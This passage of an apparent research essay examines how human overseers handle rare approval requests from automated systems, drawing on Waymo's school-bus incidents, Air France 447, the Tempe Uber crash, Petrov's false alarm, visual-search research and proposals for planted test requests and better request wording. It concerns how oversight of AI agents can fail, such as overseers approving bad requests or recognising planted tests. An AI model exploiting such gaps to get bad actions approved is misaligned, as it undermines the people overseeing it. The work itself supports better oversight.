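The NTSB did not describe what the agent's screen showed or how long the agent took to answer. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence, whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture, and why the car followed bad advice. The first two questions probably matter little. The agent was in Michigan and presumably had a US licence, since the Waymo agents who hold foreign licences work in the Philippines. Delay would have made a difference only if the connection was unusually bad, because Waymo gives the median one-way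 delay for its US centres as 0.15 seconds and the bus was stationary for long enough for several cars to pass it.

All seven companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can do that when the advice conflicts with something it has detected, such as a cyclist on the suggested route. The taxi in Austin presumably could not tell for certain what it had stopped for, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer it received.

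The question also combined two facts, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so a "No" could have meant that either was false. The question did not state that the car would drive past the bus if the agent answered "No", though a trained agent may have known this. The taxi had correctly stopped before the agent's answer led it to drive past the bus.

The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its record in March 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months and warned against guessing the cause before then. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, wrote that the passing cars had prompted the taxi to ask, but the NTSB listed both events without connecting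 them.

The Austin school district had documented 19 earlier cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses by late November 2025, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email to Waymo from the road-safety regulator NHTSA. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to an August software release. Its cars are supposed to avoid holding up buses, and after the release some that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on. Waymo's explanation did not mention remote agents. The company finished installing a correction on 17 November, eight weeks before the taxi stopped on East Oltorf Street and asked a remote agent.

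In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened afterwards, as Reuters reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The regulator will look for the causes of those later incidents but has not announced how many involved a remote agent's answer.

### A rare question for the car, a routine job for the agent

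Companies describe remote assistance in different ways. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the people who advise Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. In a letter sent to Senator Markey the same day, Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because those dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish. A Waymo agent typically joins for a few seconds, answers, and returns to a pool to wait for a request from any car in the fleet.

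The agent in Novi had not followed the taxi's journey and had to judge the scene without that context. That is the only sense of "rarely," out of the four, that clearly applied here. Agents probably handled requests routinely, since about 70 of them serve the whole fleet.

McNamara adds that Waymo's cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. Agents may therefore learn that their answers seldom matter. This could lead them to rush, but Waymo has published nothing that shows whether it does.

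Any one agent may still rarely get a question about a school bus. Keeping 70 desks staffed around the clock takes about 300 people working 40 hours a week, so if the fleet asked 300 such questions a week, each agent would get one a week on average. If most of these questions are about vehicles that are not school buses with their signals on, agents will come to expect "No", and the search experiments suggest that they could then miss more of the buses that do have their signals on. They will come to expect "Yes" if most of the questions are about such buses. Waymo has not published how many of these questions its fleet asks or how often the right answer is "Yes", so nobody outside the company can tell whether rarity contributed to the mistake.

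Lack of training doesn't obviously explain the mistake either. Waymo certifies agents separately for each kind of request, trains them on recordings of real events and retests them every six months. It measures their accuracy and response time, and takes an agent off live work immediately after a mistake. These rules should keep agents in practice and give them a reason to care, although timing them may also push them to hurry. Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning with a direct view of it. They may have ignored the law, but their behaviour suggests that the agent's mistake was not specific to remote work.

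### Air France flight 447

Unlike the agent in Novi, whose job was answering requests, the pilots of Air France 447 had almost no practice at the task they had to take over from their autopilot. On 1 June 2009 their Airbus A330 was flying over the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the readings disagreed, and the autopilot switched itself off with a warning sound. The captain had left for a rest break eight minutes earlier.

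One of the two co-pilots took the controls and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot switched off, but the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the handover, and everyone on board died.

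France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its 2012 final report that neither co-pilot had trained at high altitude for unreliable airspeed readings or for flying by hand. Holding the nose and engine power steady would have kept the aircraft flying while the pilots worked out which readings to trust. The false readings lasted less than a minute. The BEA concluded that the co-pilots did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, that the pilot flying moved the controls inappropriately, and that his colleague noticed the climb late and did not correct it firmly enough.

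The investigators also criticised the cockpit displays. The flight computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but the pilots received no clear message about it. The pilots knew that the autopilot had disconnected and had to work out why from a series of other messages. Later, the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated the stall data as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The bars that show pilots how to steer also reappeared at times with an instruction to climb, and the BEA thought he might have followed them.

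This is close to what Bainbridge feared, because people who seldom flew by hand had seconds to understand an unusual situation. The co-pilots also handled their aircraft much worse than the airline pilots Casner and colleagues tested. Surprise may explain some of the difference, since the simulator pilots knew they were being tested. An overseer whose software agent has paused would have more time, but could know just as little about why it had paused.

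### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber expected the car's safety driver to watch the road and take over whenever the software went wrong, but the car did not alert the driver until it was too late to prevent the crash.

According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay at this point to stop the car from braking violently at false alarms. The alert therefore sounded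 0.2 seconds before the impact, far too late for the driver to take over. At 39 miles an hour, a car covers about three and a half metres in that time.

The driver of the Uber test car had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and the NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her. It calculated that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing the risks inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

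The Tempe crash is thus a case about vigilance more than about answering requests. The driver's task resembled that of an engineer watching an agent's actions scroll past, and the crash is part of the argument for having a machine ask. But if the software had asked earlier, by sounding an alert for every object it could not classify, the driver would have heard many false alarms, and people learn to ignore those.

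### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the bunker near Moscow that received the warning. His job was to judge it and report to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide on a response. According to David Hoffman's 1999 account in The Washington Post, Petrov reported a false alarm after about five minutes. Ground radar later confirmed that no missiles were coming. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently set off the alarm.

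Petrov gave several reasons for judging the warning false. He had learned to expect a huge number of missiles in an American attack, so five made no sense. He did not trust the warning system because it was new, though the computer had rated the warning as highly reliable. He also had no confirmation from radar. He was relying on knowledge that the signal did not contain, namely what a real attack should look like and how far to trust the system. He later said that he had never been certain.

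The outcome alone does not prove that Petrov judged well. An officer who called every alarm false without looking at it would also have been right that night, and would have had a perfect record because real attacks were so unlikely. Similarly, an overseer who approves everything has a nearly perfect record when bad requests are rare. The agent in Novi also answered "No" and was wrong. Petrov's reasons are better evidence of good judgment than his answer is, but he gave them in interviews years later, when he knew the alarm had been false.

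The record is also thinner than for the other three cases, because the Soviet government kept the incident secret and the public account depends mainly on Petrov and on his former commander, who described it in the 1990s. How close the world came to war is disputed. Russia's mission to the United Nations stated in 2006 that neither country would have used nuclear weapons on evidence from a single warning system, which would make Petrov one of several checks.

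### What a single case can establish

One case is enough to refute a general assurance. The Austin taxi followed wrong advice and broke the law, so such cars do not always reject bad answers. Cases can also reveal mechanisms that an experimenter might not think to test, such as a stall warning that stops when the stall gets worse. The table compares what each person was missing.

| Case | What the machine signalled | What the person needed to know | Where that information was |
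|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | A question about a school bus | Whether its lights and stop arms were active | At the scene, and possibly on the agent's screen |
| Air France 447 | The autopilot was off | The airspeed readings had failed | In the flight computers |
| Tempe | An alert 0.2 seconds before impact | Someone was crossing the road | In the car's software, and visible to a driver watching the road |
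| Petrov | Five missile launches | Sunlight had misled the satellites | Nowhere at the time |

The machines in the second and third cases, and Grigorev's agent, had useful information that they did not pass on in time. The people involved might have done better with a fuller or earlier message, even without more practice or closer attention.

Claims about what caused an accident need more care because investigators cannot rerun it, and some of their conclusions are firmer than others. The NTSB could calculate from speeds and distances whether an attentive driver in Tempe would have had time to react. The BEA could establish that the co-pilots lacked certain training, but it could not test whether they would have recovered the aircraft with that training.

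The BEA examined a dozen or so earlier flights on which A330s and the closely related A340s had lost their airspeed readings in cruise. All of them landed safely, and most stayed within about a thousand feet of their cruising altitude. Several of those crews had not followed the official procedure either, so omitting it was not enough to cause a crash. An investigator who had studied only flight 447 could easily have given the omission too much weight.

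### How outcomes decide which cases people hear about

Flight 447 has a long official report because 228 people died, while most crews who coped with the same failure are known only to specialists. Near misses are also recorded unevenly. Koopman points out that most reports of Waymo cars passing school buses come from Austin, primarily because buses there carry automatic cameras. In Atlanta, somebody has to see it happen, so the known incidents partly reflect where buses have cameras.

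Even if every mistake were on record, calculating an error rate would also require the number of times things went right. Education Week (2026) quotes a Waymo executive as saying that the company's cars encounter school buses "thousands" of times a week. That figure covers the whole country, so dividing Austin's 19 incidents by it would not give a rate for Austin. It also doesn't separate out the encounters in which a car asked for help, so it can't be used to measure how well the agents judged. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA has marked its own total of incidents as confidential. It also quotes Waymo's statement that the company has received no citations since March.

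Selecting cases by outcome can make it seem that rare requests cause mistakes. Suppose that investigators study ten overseers who each approved a disastrous action, and find that nine had not received a request in the previous month. If nine in ten of the overseers who refused such actions had also waited that long, the wait does not explain the mistakes. Accident files contain only the overseers who approved, so they don't allow this comparison. Petrov's case could lead to the opposite error. His success might suggest that people judge well when a decision is grave and unusual, but the case is famous because it ended well.

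Companies with many agents could properly test whether agents make more mistakes on a kind of question they have not seen for weeks. Waymo could do this because it logs every exchange between its agents and its cars, including the correct answers, and checks a sample for quality. The company treats its detailed incident records as trade secrets.

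## Trials of practice, planted cases and feedback

Psychologists have spent about twenty years looking for ways to help people find rare targets in pictures. Most attempts failed, and many of those that worked also caused more false alarms. An organisation could use these methods on its overseers, though researchers have hardly tested them on people who answer an AI's requests.

### Bursts of frequent targets

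In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported seven attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including having people search in pairs, making them answer more slowly and mixing common targets in with the rare ones. According to Peltier and Becker, only one method helped people find more of the rare targets. Chen and Howe mention a partial exception in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016). People found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently, but a water bottle in 44 percent of the pictures did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1 percent.

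The method that worked was to interrupt the task with bursts of practice. People trained on 300 simulated baggage scans, half of which contained a target, and then judged 1,000 scans without feedback, 2 percent of which contained one. Ten times along the way, the researchers inserted a burst of 40 scans, half with a target, and gave feedback on those. People then missed no larger a share of targets when they were rare than when they were common. They also raised more false alarms, and their d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had lowered their criterion.

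In another version, described in *Curing the prevalence effect in visual search*, people lowered their criterion during each burst and raised it again as soon as targets became rare. Giving feedback only during the bursts worked better, which fits the finding that feedback on a long run of rare targets makes people stricter.

Chen and Howe describe two later studies, with newly trained airport screeners and with cytologists, in which bursts lowered the criterion and also raised d′. They add that the effect of a burst wears off over a few dozen pictures. That would be a serious drawback for someone who screens bags all day, but less so for an overseer who gets one request a month, because the organisation could run the burst just before the request. At the pace of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, 40 practice requests would take a little over 20 minutes, and a software agent can usually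 stay paused that long. Such a warm-up is untested, and it would probably make the overseer more likely to refuse good requests as well as bad ones.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other methods researchers have since tried. Using an eye tracker to show people which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at made no difference. Filming people while they searched improved their detection overall, but the gap between rare and common targets remained. The gap disappeared when people were told to pick the object that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was present. It returned when a later study also asked people whether the object they had chosen was a target. An overseer might likewise pick out the riskiest step in an agent's plan and still approve it.

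### Planting targets among real ones

Becker and colleagues tried scattering the extra targets among the real pictures instead of grouping them in a burst. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. Each judged one block of 250 real pictures and another of 250 real pictures plus 50 extra ones. A tenth of the real pictures contained a T, and the students got feedback only on the extra pictures. For 50 students, every extra picture contained a T and appeared at a random point, which raised the prevalence in that block from 10 to 25 percent. The other 52 saw the extra pictures in a single burst, and half of those pictures contained a T.

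In both groups, students found more of the real Ts in the block with the extra pictures, without raising more false alarms. The two methods worked about equally well. Scattered pictures also let an employer follow a person's performance through the day and notice when they need a break.

The second experiment tested whether the benefit extends to targets that nobody has planted. In it, 160 students looked for a T or an O, each of which appeared in a tenth of the real pictures. The researchers varied how many of the 50 planted pictures showed each letter. The table gives the improvement for a letter as an effect size, the average gain in hit rate divided by the spread of gains between people.

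| Share of planted pictures that showed the letter | Improvement in finding it (d) |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.16 (not reliable) |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

Students got no better at finding a letter that was never among the planted cases, even though they spent longer on each picture before answering "absent". If an organisation planted only risky deletions, its overseers might therefore get better at catching those but no better at catching leaks of customer data.

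An eye-tracking experiment with 32 students suggests why. Planting raised the hit rate from 68 to 76 percent. Among pictures that had a target, the share in which students never looked at it fell from 17.8 to 12.5 percent. Students were about as likely as before to look at a target and dismiss it. They looked first at the objects that resembled the letter they had seen most often in planted pictures, and they did not inspect more objects before giving up.

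In the last experiment, some of the 81 students got feedback on the planted pictures, while the others got none and could not tell planted pictures from real ones. Planting helped about as much without feedback, so Becker and colleagues conclude that it works mainly by making the target seem more common. They still recommend feedback, partly because a planted target can't change how common targets seem to someone who overlooks it.

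### Better detection or a readier "yes"

Becker and colleagues think that planting cases may improve people's ability to detect targets, because hits rose and false alarms did not. Most earlier research, including the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, attributes the effects of prevalence to the criterion instead.

False alarms were so rare that Becker and colleagues could not calculate d′ or c, so a change in criterion could have gone unnoticed. For example, if people with a d′ of 3.5 lowered their threshold from 3.0 to 2.7, their hit rate would rise from 69 to 79 percent, but their false-alarm rate would rise only from 0.13 to 0.35 percent. Over 120 pictures without a target, that is one extra false alarm for every four people, which would be hard to see among occasional careless key presses.

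The eye movements are better evidence for their view, because a lower criterion alone would not change where people look first. This mechanism could help an overseer find the one bad line in a night's log, but not judge a one-line request, where there is nothing to search. Any benefit there would have to come from a lower criterion or closer attention.

The increase in false alarms becomes obvious when harmless cases look more like targets. Chen and Howe wanted to improve on the practice in Victoria, Australia, where two radiologists read every mammogram and a third decides if they disagree. In their alternative, only one person read each image first, and the time saved went into reading planted images that always contained a target. Planting about 71 images for every 100 real ones raised the prevalence of targets from 4 percent to 44 percent. Reviewers then checked whatever the first reader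 had marked.

When fuzzy disks stood in for tumours, people found more targets than under double reading, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20 percent, and d′ did not improve. An easier version with letters gave weak evidence of a higher d′. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Only 13 people, all untrained, served as first readers in both conditions, so the study could have missed a modest gain in d′.

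Chen and Howe told the radiologists about the planted images and why they were there, because a clinic could not deceive them, but the criterion still fell. An organisation may therefore be able to tell its overseers that some requests are tests and still get much of the effect.

### Feedback, motivation and reward

Giving feedback on every real case tends to make the problem worse, and it is seldom possible. *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021), a study of people who compare faces with identity cards, points out that an employer who could tell after every case whether the checker was right would not need the checker. Planted cases partly avoid this difficulty because the employer knows their answers.

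Schwark and colleagues gave people false feedback, telling them they had missed a target in 20 percent of the pictures they had correctly called empty. People then found more targets and raised more false alarms, though they were also earning and losing points, which may have contributed.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* tested false feedback without points. Volunteers with no medical training looked for cancers in 500 mammograms, 4 percent of which had one. After each block, the researchers told some volunteers that most people miss 20 percent of cancers and that they were missing about 40 percent. These volunteers then missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than a group without feedback, with no significant change in d′. Telling people they were doing better than average had no effect. When the researchers told another group that both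 their misses and their false alarms were worse than average, false alarms rose and misses did not clearly fall.

An employer could not keep this up for long, because overseers who discovered that the figures were invented would have reason to doubt the true ones.

The same study tried two honest appeals. Signing a pledge to search carefully reduced misses and raised d′ when people were looking for a T among Ls, but made no difference with mammograms. The researchers suspect that people looking for cancer were already trying hard. But a passage stressing the danger of missed diagnoses did reduce misses in the mammogram task, without a detectable rise in false alarms. Each group had only 20 people, and each experiment lasted one session. An overseer who read the same warning above every request for a year would probably stop noticing it.

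Rewarding people more for finding rare targets can help too, but studies conflict. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023), online volunteers looked for three targets, some rarer than others. When the rarer targets earned more points, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets earned the same. Prevalence still affected performance more than reward did, though the points only bought entries in a £25 lottery. An earlier study by Navalpakkam and colleagues found that higher rewards could restore the detection of rare targets, but two other studies contradicted it.

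An employer can also pay people for catching planted errors, as in the model by Yin and colleagues. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners according to how many planted threats they find.

### Planted threats at airports

The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar operators and industrial inspectors.

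Many airports use threat image projection, software that adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. When a screener presses a button to report something suspicious, the software immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener checks the scan again without the planted image, and if it wasn't, staff inspect the bag. In *Threat Image Projection*, the US Transportation Security Administration says it uses the software daily to test its officers and plan their training.

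Some evidence suggests that this improves detection. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues, who found that screeners detected more threats at airports with the system than at airports without it, and considered it more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways. The US government keeps its own performance data secret.

More is known about how well planted threats measure a screener's ability. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. The software added a threat to 2.9 percent of bags. The researchers compared screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had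 about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

Screeners caught 79 percent of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than their scores on planted images suggested. The planted-image scores are therefore more useful for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would catch. The scores also became less informative over the four years, as the average rose towards 90 percent and most screeners scored about the same. The screeners may have become more skilled or just learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy images.

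### What planted requests would do for an overseer

Suppose an overseer answers 100 real requests a year, two of them bad, and the organisation adds 20 planted bad ones. Now 22 of the 120 requests are bad, so prevalence rises from 2 to 18 percent. The table shows the results of the threshold formula for a person with a d′ of 2 who tries to make as few mistakes as possible and treats planted requests like real ones.

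| Per year | No planted requests | 20 planted bad requests |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 2% | 18% |
| Share of bad requests refused | 17% | 60% |
| Real bad requests refused, out of 2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Good requests refused, out of 98 | 0.2 | 4 |

Planted requests prevent almost one real miss a year but cause nearly four more mistaken refusals. Ignoring the time spent on them, they are worthwhile if a miss is more than about four and a half times as bad as a mistaken refusal, which is very likely the case for an agent that can delete a production database.

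Planted requests also show how often the overseer misses bad ones, but at these rates they do so slowly. An overseer who misses a share m of bad requests will catch n planted ones in a row with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a perfect record:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Planted requests without a miss | Miss rate could still be | Time needed at one a month | Time needed at 20 a year |
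|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 1 year | 7 months |
| 20 | 14% | 20 months | 1 year |
| 60 | 5% | 5 years | 3 years |
| 299 | 1% | 25 years | 15 years |

The average screener in the study by Buser and colleagues saw 345 planted images in half a year, so would have reached 60 in about a month. An overseer who gets one planted request a month needs five years, during which the agent will have changed several times and the overseer may have left. Pooling results is faster. If 30 overseers each catch two planted requests, the organisation reaches 60 within weeks, but the 5 percent bound then applies to the group's average. An overseer who misses half of all bad requests still has a one-in-four chance of catching both and going unnoticed.

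Ranking overseers against one another takes even more data. Psychologists measure how well a score does this by its reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences and not luck. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that the images were hard enough. They confirmed that a standard formula predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes k times as long:

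new reliability = k × old / (1 + (k − 1) × old).

With 20 planted requests a year instead of 100, k is 0.2 and reliability falls to 0.32. If overseers differ from one another about as much as screeners do, roughly two thirds of the variation in their yearly scores would be due to luck. Buser and colleagues advise a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone, and reaching that level took 214 images on average. An overseer who gets 20 planted requests a year would need more than ten years to see that many.

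An overseer who refuses everything would also get a perfect score on planted bad requests. The organisation therefore needs to plant some harmless requests that look risky and count how many the overseer refuses. The airport software recorded hits and misses on planted threats but could not identify false alarms. Adding 20 planted harmless requests to the example would lower the share of bad requests only slightly, from 18 to 16 percent.

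### Recognisable tests and unfamiliar failures

Planted cases lose much of their value if people can recognise them. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 airport screeners rated 600 images with planted threats and considered 34 percent unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others were in places where no attacker would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65 percent of the images unrealistic when the software had placed the threat on loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent when it had placed the threat in a bag. The researchers had first spent an hour teaching the screeners what to look for, so people at work may notice less. When asked simply whether the planted item looked artificial, the screeners said yes for 14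 percent of the images.

A planted request from a software agent might look real on the screen but turn out to be fake when the overseer investigates. An engineer who checks what uses a database before approving its deletion will find out at once if the database does not exist. The most careful overseers would then be the first to recognise the tests. To avoid this, the organisation would have to build a convincing copy of the system, or plant requests about real databases and block the deletion if the overseer approves it. The second method is easier but dangerous if the block fails.

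Also, the organisation can plant only failures it has thought of. The students tested by Becker and colleagues got no benefit for the unplanted letter, and the water bottle did not help people find guns. But the bursts in 2007 used different guns and knives from those in the real scans, and people still improved. Becker and colleagues suggest that a varied set of planted weapons might help people find weapons in general, but they have not tested this. For an overseer, this approach would mean planting many kinds of dangerous request and regularly adding new ones, perhaps modelled on incidents at other companies.

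The time that planted requests take depends on how many real ones there are. At ten minutes each, 20 planted requests a year take less than three and a half hours. Someone who answered 100 real requests a day would have to answer about 70 planted ones as well to reach the prevalence that Chen and Howe used.

Planted requests also distort the overseer's idea of the real risk. In the example, 20 of the 22 bad requests are tests. An overseer who gets feedback could start to assume that every suspicious request is a test, or decide that the agent is much less reliable than it is. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) points out that people can make search errors when the prevalence they expect differs from the true one.

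Buser and colleagues also worry that screeners who meet threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the software reveals that nothing in it was planted. In the example, the overseer refuses about five real requests a year, and 1.2 of them are bad, so a refused request that turns out not to be a test still has nearly a one-in-four chance of being bad. Occasional covert tests help, because the software does not reveal them. The organisation could also tell its overseers how many requests it plants and how many real ones have proved bad, though knowing the true rate might undo part of the shift in criterion.

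### Taking the work back at intervals

Judging planted requests gives overseers little practice in doing the work. They can get that practice by occasionally taking over a task from the machine. In the 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people spent three half-hour sessions in a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment, with an automatic routine monitoring the engines. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. In a second group, only the people who had been watching the routine poorly took over. Other participants left the engine monitoring to the routine throughout.

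All groups caught few of the routine's failures in the first 40 minutes. Both groups that then did the task by hand for ten minutes caught more failures afterwards than the people who did not. Giving the task back only to those who needed it therefore also worked, and would save time in an organisation that knows who they are. The experiment followed people for less than an hour afterwards, so it cannot show how often overseers would have to do the task by hand to stay alert for months. The benefit probably came from renewed attention to the engines, because 40 minutes is too short to forget a simple monitoring task.

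The engineer with the sleeping agent might get similar practice by carrying out every tenth migration by hand, or by investigating an old database before reading what the agent found. Either would exercise the kind of skill that the airline pilots had lost. It would also take hours and expose real systems to the mistakes of an engineer who is out of practice, so the first attempts should be made on a test copy.

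### Spacing refresher training

Refresher training is the usual alternative. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) warns that performance during training poorly predicts what people can still do after months without practice. A test on the last day of a course therefore reveals little about how an overseer will handle a request that arrives months later. A planted request after a similar gap is a much better test.

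Experiments generally find that people learn better from several short sessions spread over time than from one long one. In *Spacing Effects in Learning*, Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008) taught people obscure facts, had them review the facts once and tested them up to a year later. The best gap before the review was longer when people had to remember the facts for longer, and was several weeks for a test after a year. In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues (2019) compared hospital staff who had refreshers every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months. Those who practised monthly did best after a year. Resuscitation, like an overseer's work, is rare and important, but much of it is a fixed physical routine.

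How often overseers need a refresher depends on how fast their skill fades. In the invented formula for an overseer's accuracy, keeping accuracy above 85 percent takes a refresher about every 30 days, assuming each one fully restores the skill. If the skill faded at the slower rate researchers have estimated for physical procedures, every three months would be enough. An organisation could start with monthly sessions and lengthen the gap as long as overseers still did well at the start of each session, before any practice. It can also hold a session early when it knows the agent is about to start something dangerous, such as moving a live database.

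Organisations often avoid measuring whether people have kept a skill. Ghodsian, Bjork and Benjamin (1997) describe managers who settle on "a policy of ignorance", because evidence of inadequate training could expose the training institution to legal and financial penalties. A poor result also creates pressure to retrain or dismiss the person, and retraining costs money. The same incentives would apply to a company that planted requests its overseers should refuse and found that they approved most of them.

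## How to write and route a rare request

Training and practice prepare the overseer. Developers can also improve the request, and one change to its design reaches every overseer at once. Suppose that the agent in the example of the sleeping engineer sends this message at 5 a.m.:

> The migration is almost finished. There is an old database, customers_old, that nothing seems to use. OK to delete it? Yes / No

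Researchers have tested some ways to improve such a request, but not on people who had gone weeks or months without one. Other improvements are inferred from different tasks, and a few have only been proposed.

### Machines ask about what they find hardest

An agent that rarely asks will ask about the cases it cannot settle itself, and people may be unable to settle them either. Lang and Baum ran into this problem in 1992, when they tried to teach a neural network to read handwritten digits. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) report in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that the learning algorithm chose which images people would label, and that a typical one was a random-looking blur halfway between a 5 and a 7. People labelled these images so inconsistently that the attempt failed.

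Photographs can cause the same trouble. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked people whether an animal was present in pictures from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. On a large set of these pictures, individual volunteers had been right 96 percent of the time and the AI 97 percent. The researchers set the AI to hand over the 1 percent of pictures where its score was least reliable, and showed 80 of those to 198 people recruited online, who were right only 58 percent of the time. The researchers had picked the 80 so that the AI was wrong on half of them, which made the set harder than the usual handed-over pictures. But on the half that the AI got wrong, where it most needed help, people did no better than chance.

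Unlike someone looking at a photograph, the overseer of a software agent can go and find out more, for example by phoning the billing team. The agent should therefore ask for information it cannot get itself, not for a second opinion on evidence it has already failed to interpret. Developers should also test overseers on the cases the agent really sends, since accuracy on ordinary cases may be a poor guide to accuracy on those.

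The wording of the handover matters too. Bondi and colleagues found that people did better (62 percent) when they saw a note that the AI had deferred to them, without its guess. The researchers think the note led people to expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder. When people saw the AI's guess and no note, they were right on only 42 percent of the pictures that the AI had got wrong.

Such a note can also do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients who were short of breath for up to three reasons at once. For some patients, the AI gave its opinion on some of the causes and showed the message "the model defers to you" for the others. On the causes that the AI left open, clinicians missed 42 percent of the treatments that patients needed, compared with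 31 percent without AI. They gave no more unnecessary treatments than without AI. All had ticked a box confirming that a deferral was not an opinion, but many may still have taken it to mean that the cause was absent. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference. Clinicians who had used such tools before showed almost no increase in missed treatments, although they differed from the rest in age and training.

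The two studies are consistent if the danger comes from showing some answers while leaving others out. The note in Bondi and colleagues' study concerned the only question, whereas the clinicians saw some answers and had to notice that others were missing. An agent's request usually resembles the clinicians' screen, because it lists several things the agent has checked and one it has not. The request should therefore put the open question first and require a separate answer to it.

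### The form of the question

"OK to delete it?" is a yes-or-no question, and people in search experiments answer such questions less well when targets are rare. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* (Taylor and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments, with about 40 adults each, that avoided this problem by asking people to pick the item most like the target.

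In *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*, Gillies and Kosovicheva brought the effect back, with both letters and videos of roads, by adding a yes-or-no question about the chosen item. When people clicked on the most hazardous spot in a road video, they found the hazards however rare they were, but rarity still affected their answers when they had to decide whether a driver would need to respond.

An agent could ask the engineer to do only the first step and leave the second to software. For example, it could ask which program is most likely to need the database next, and the approval tool could then check whether that program has a job scheduled. Becker and colleagues object that picking a most suspicious item is a false alarm whenever there is no target, which would stop an airport queue. For an overseer who gets a dozen requests a year, it would trigger only a dozen automatic checks. Nobody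 has tried this with agents, and it fails if the engineer doesn't think of the billing program at all.

Each question should also ask about one fact, unlike the question that the taxi in Austin asked about the school bus.

### Judging before seeing the advice

If an overseer reads the agent's recommendation first, it may shape what they notice afterwards. Designers try to prevent this with cognitive forcing, which means arranging the task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

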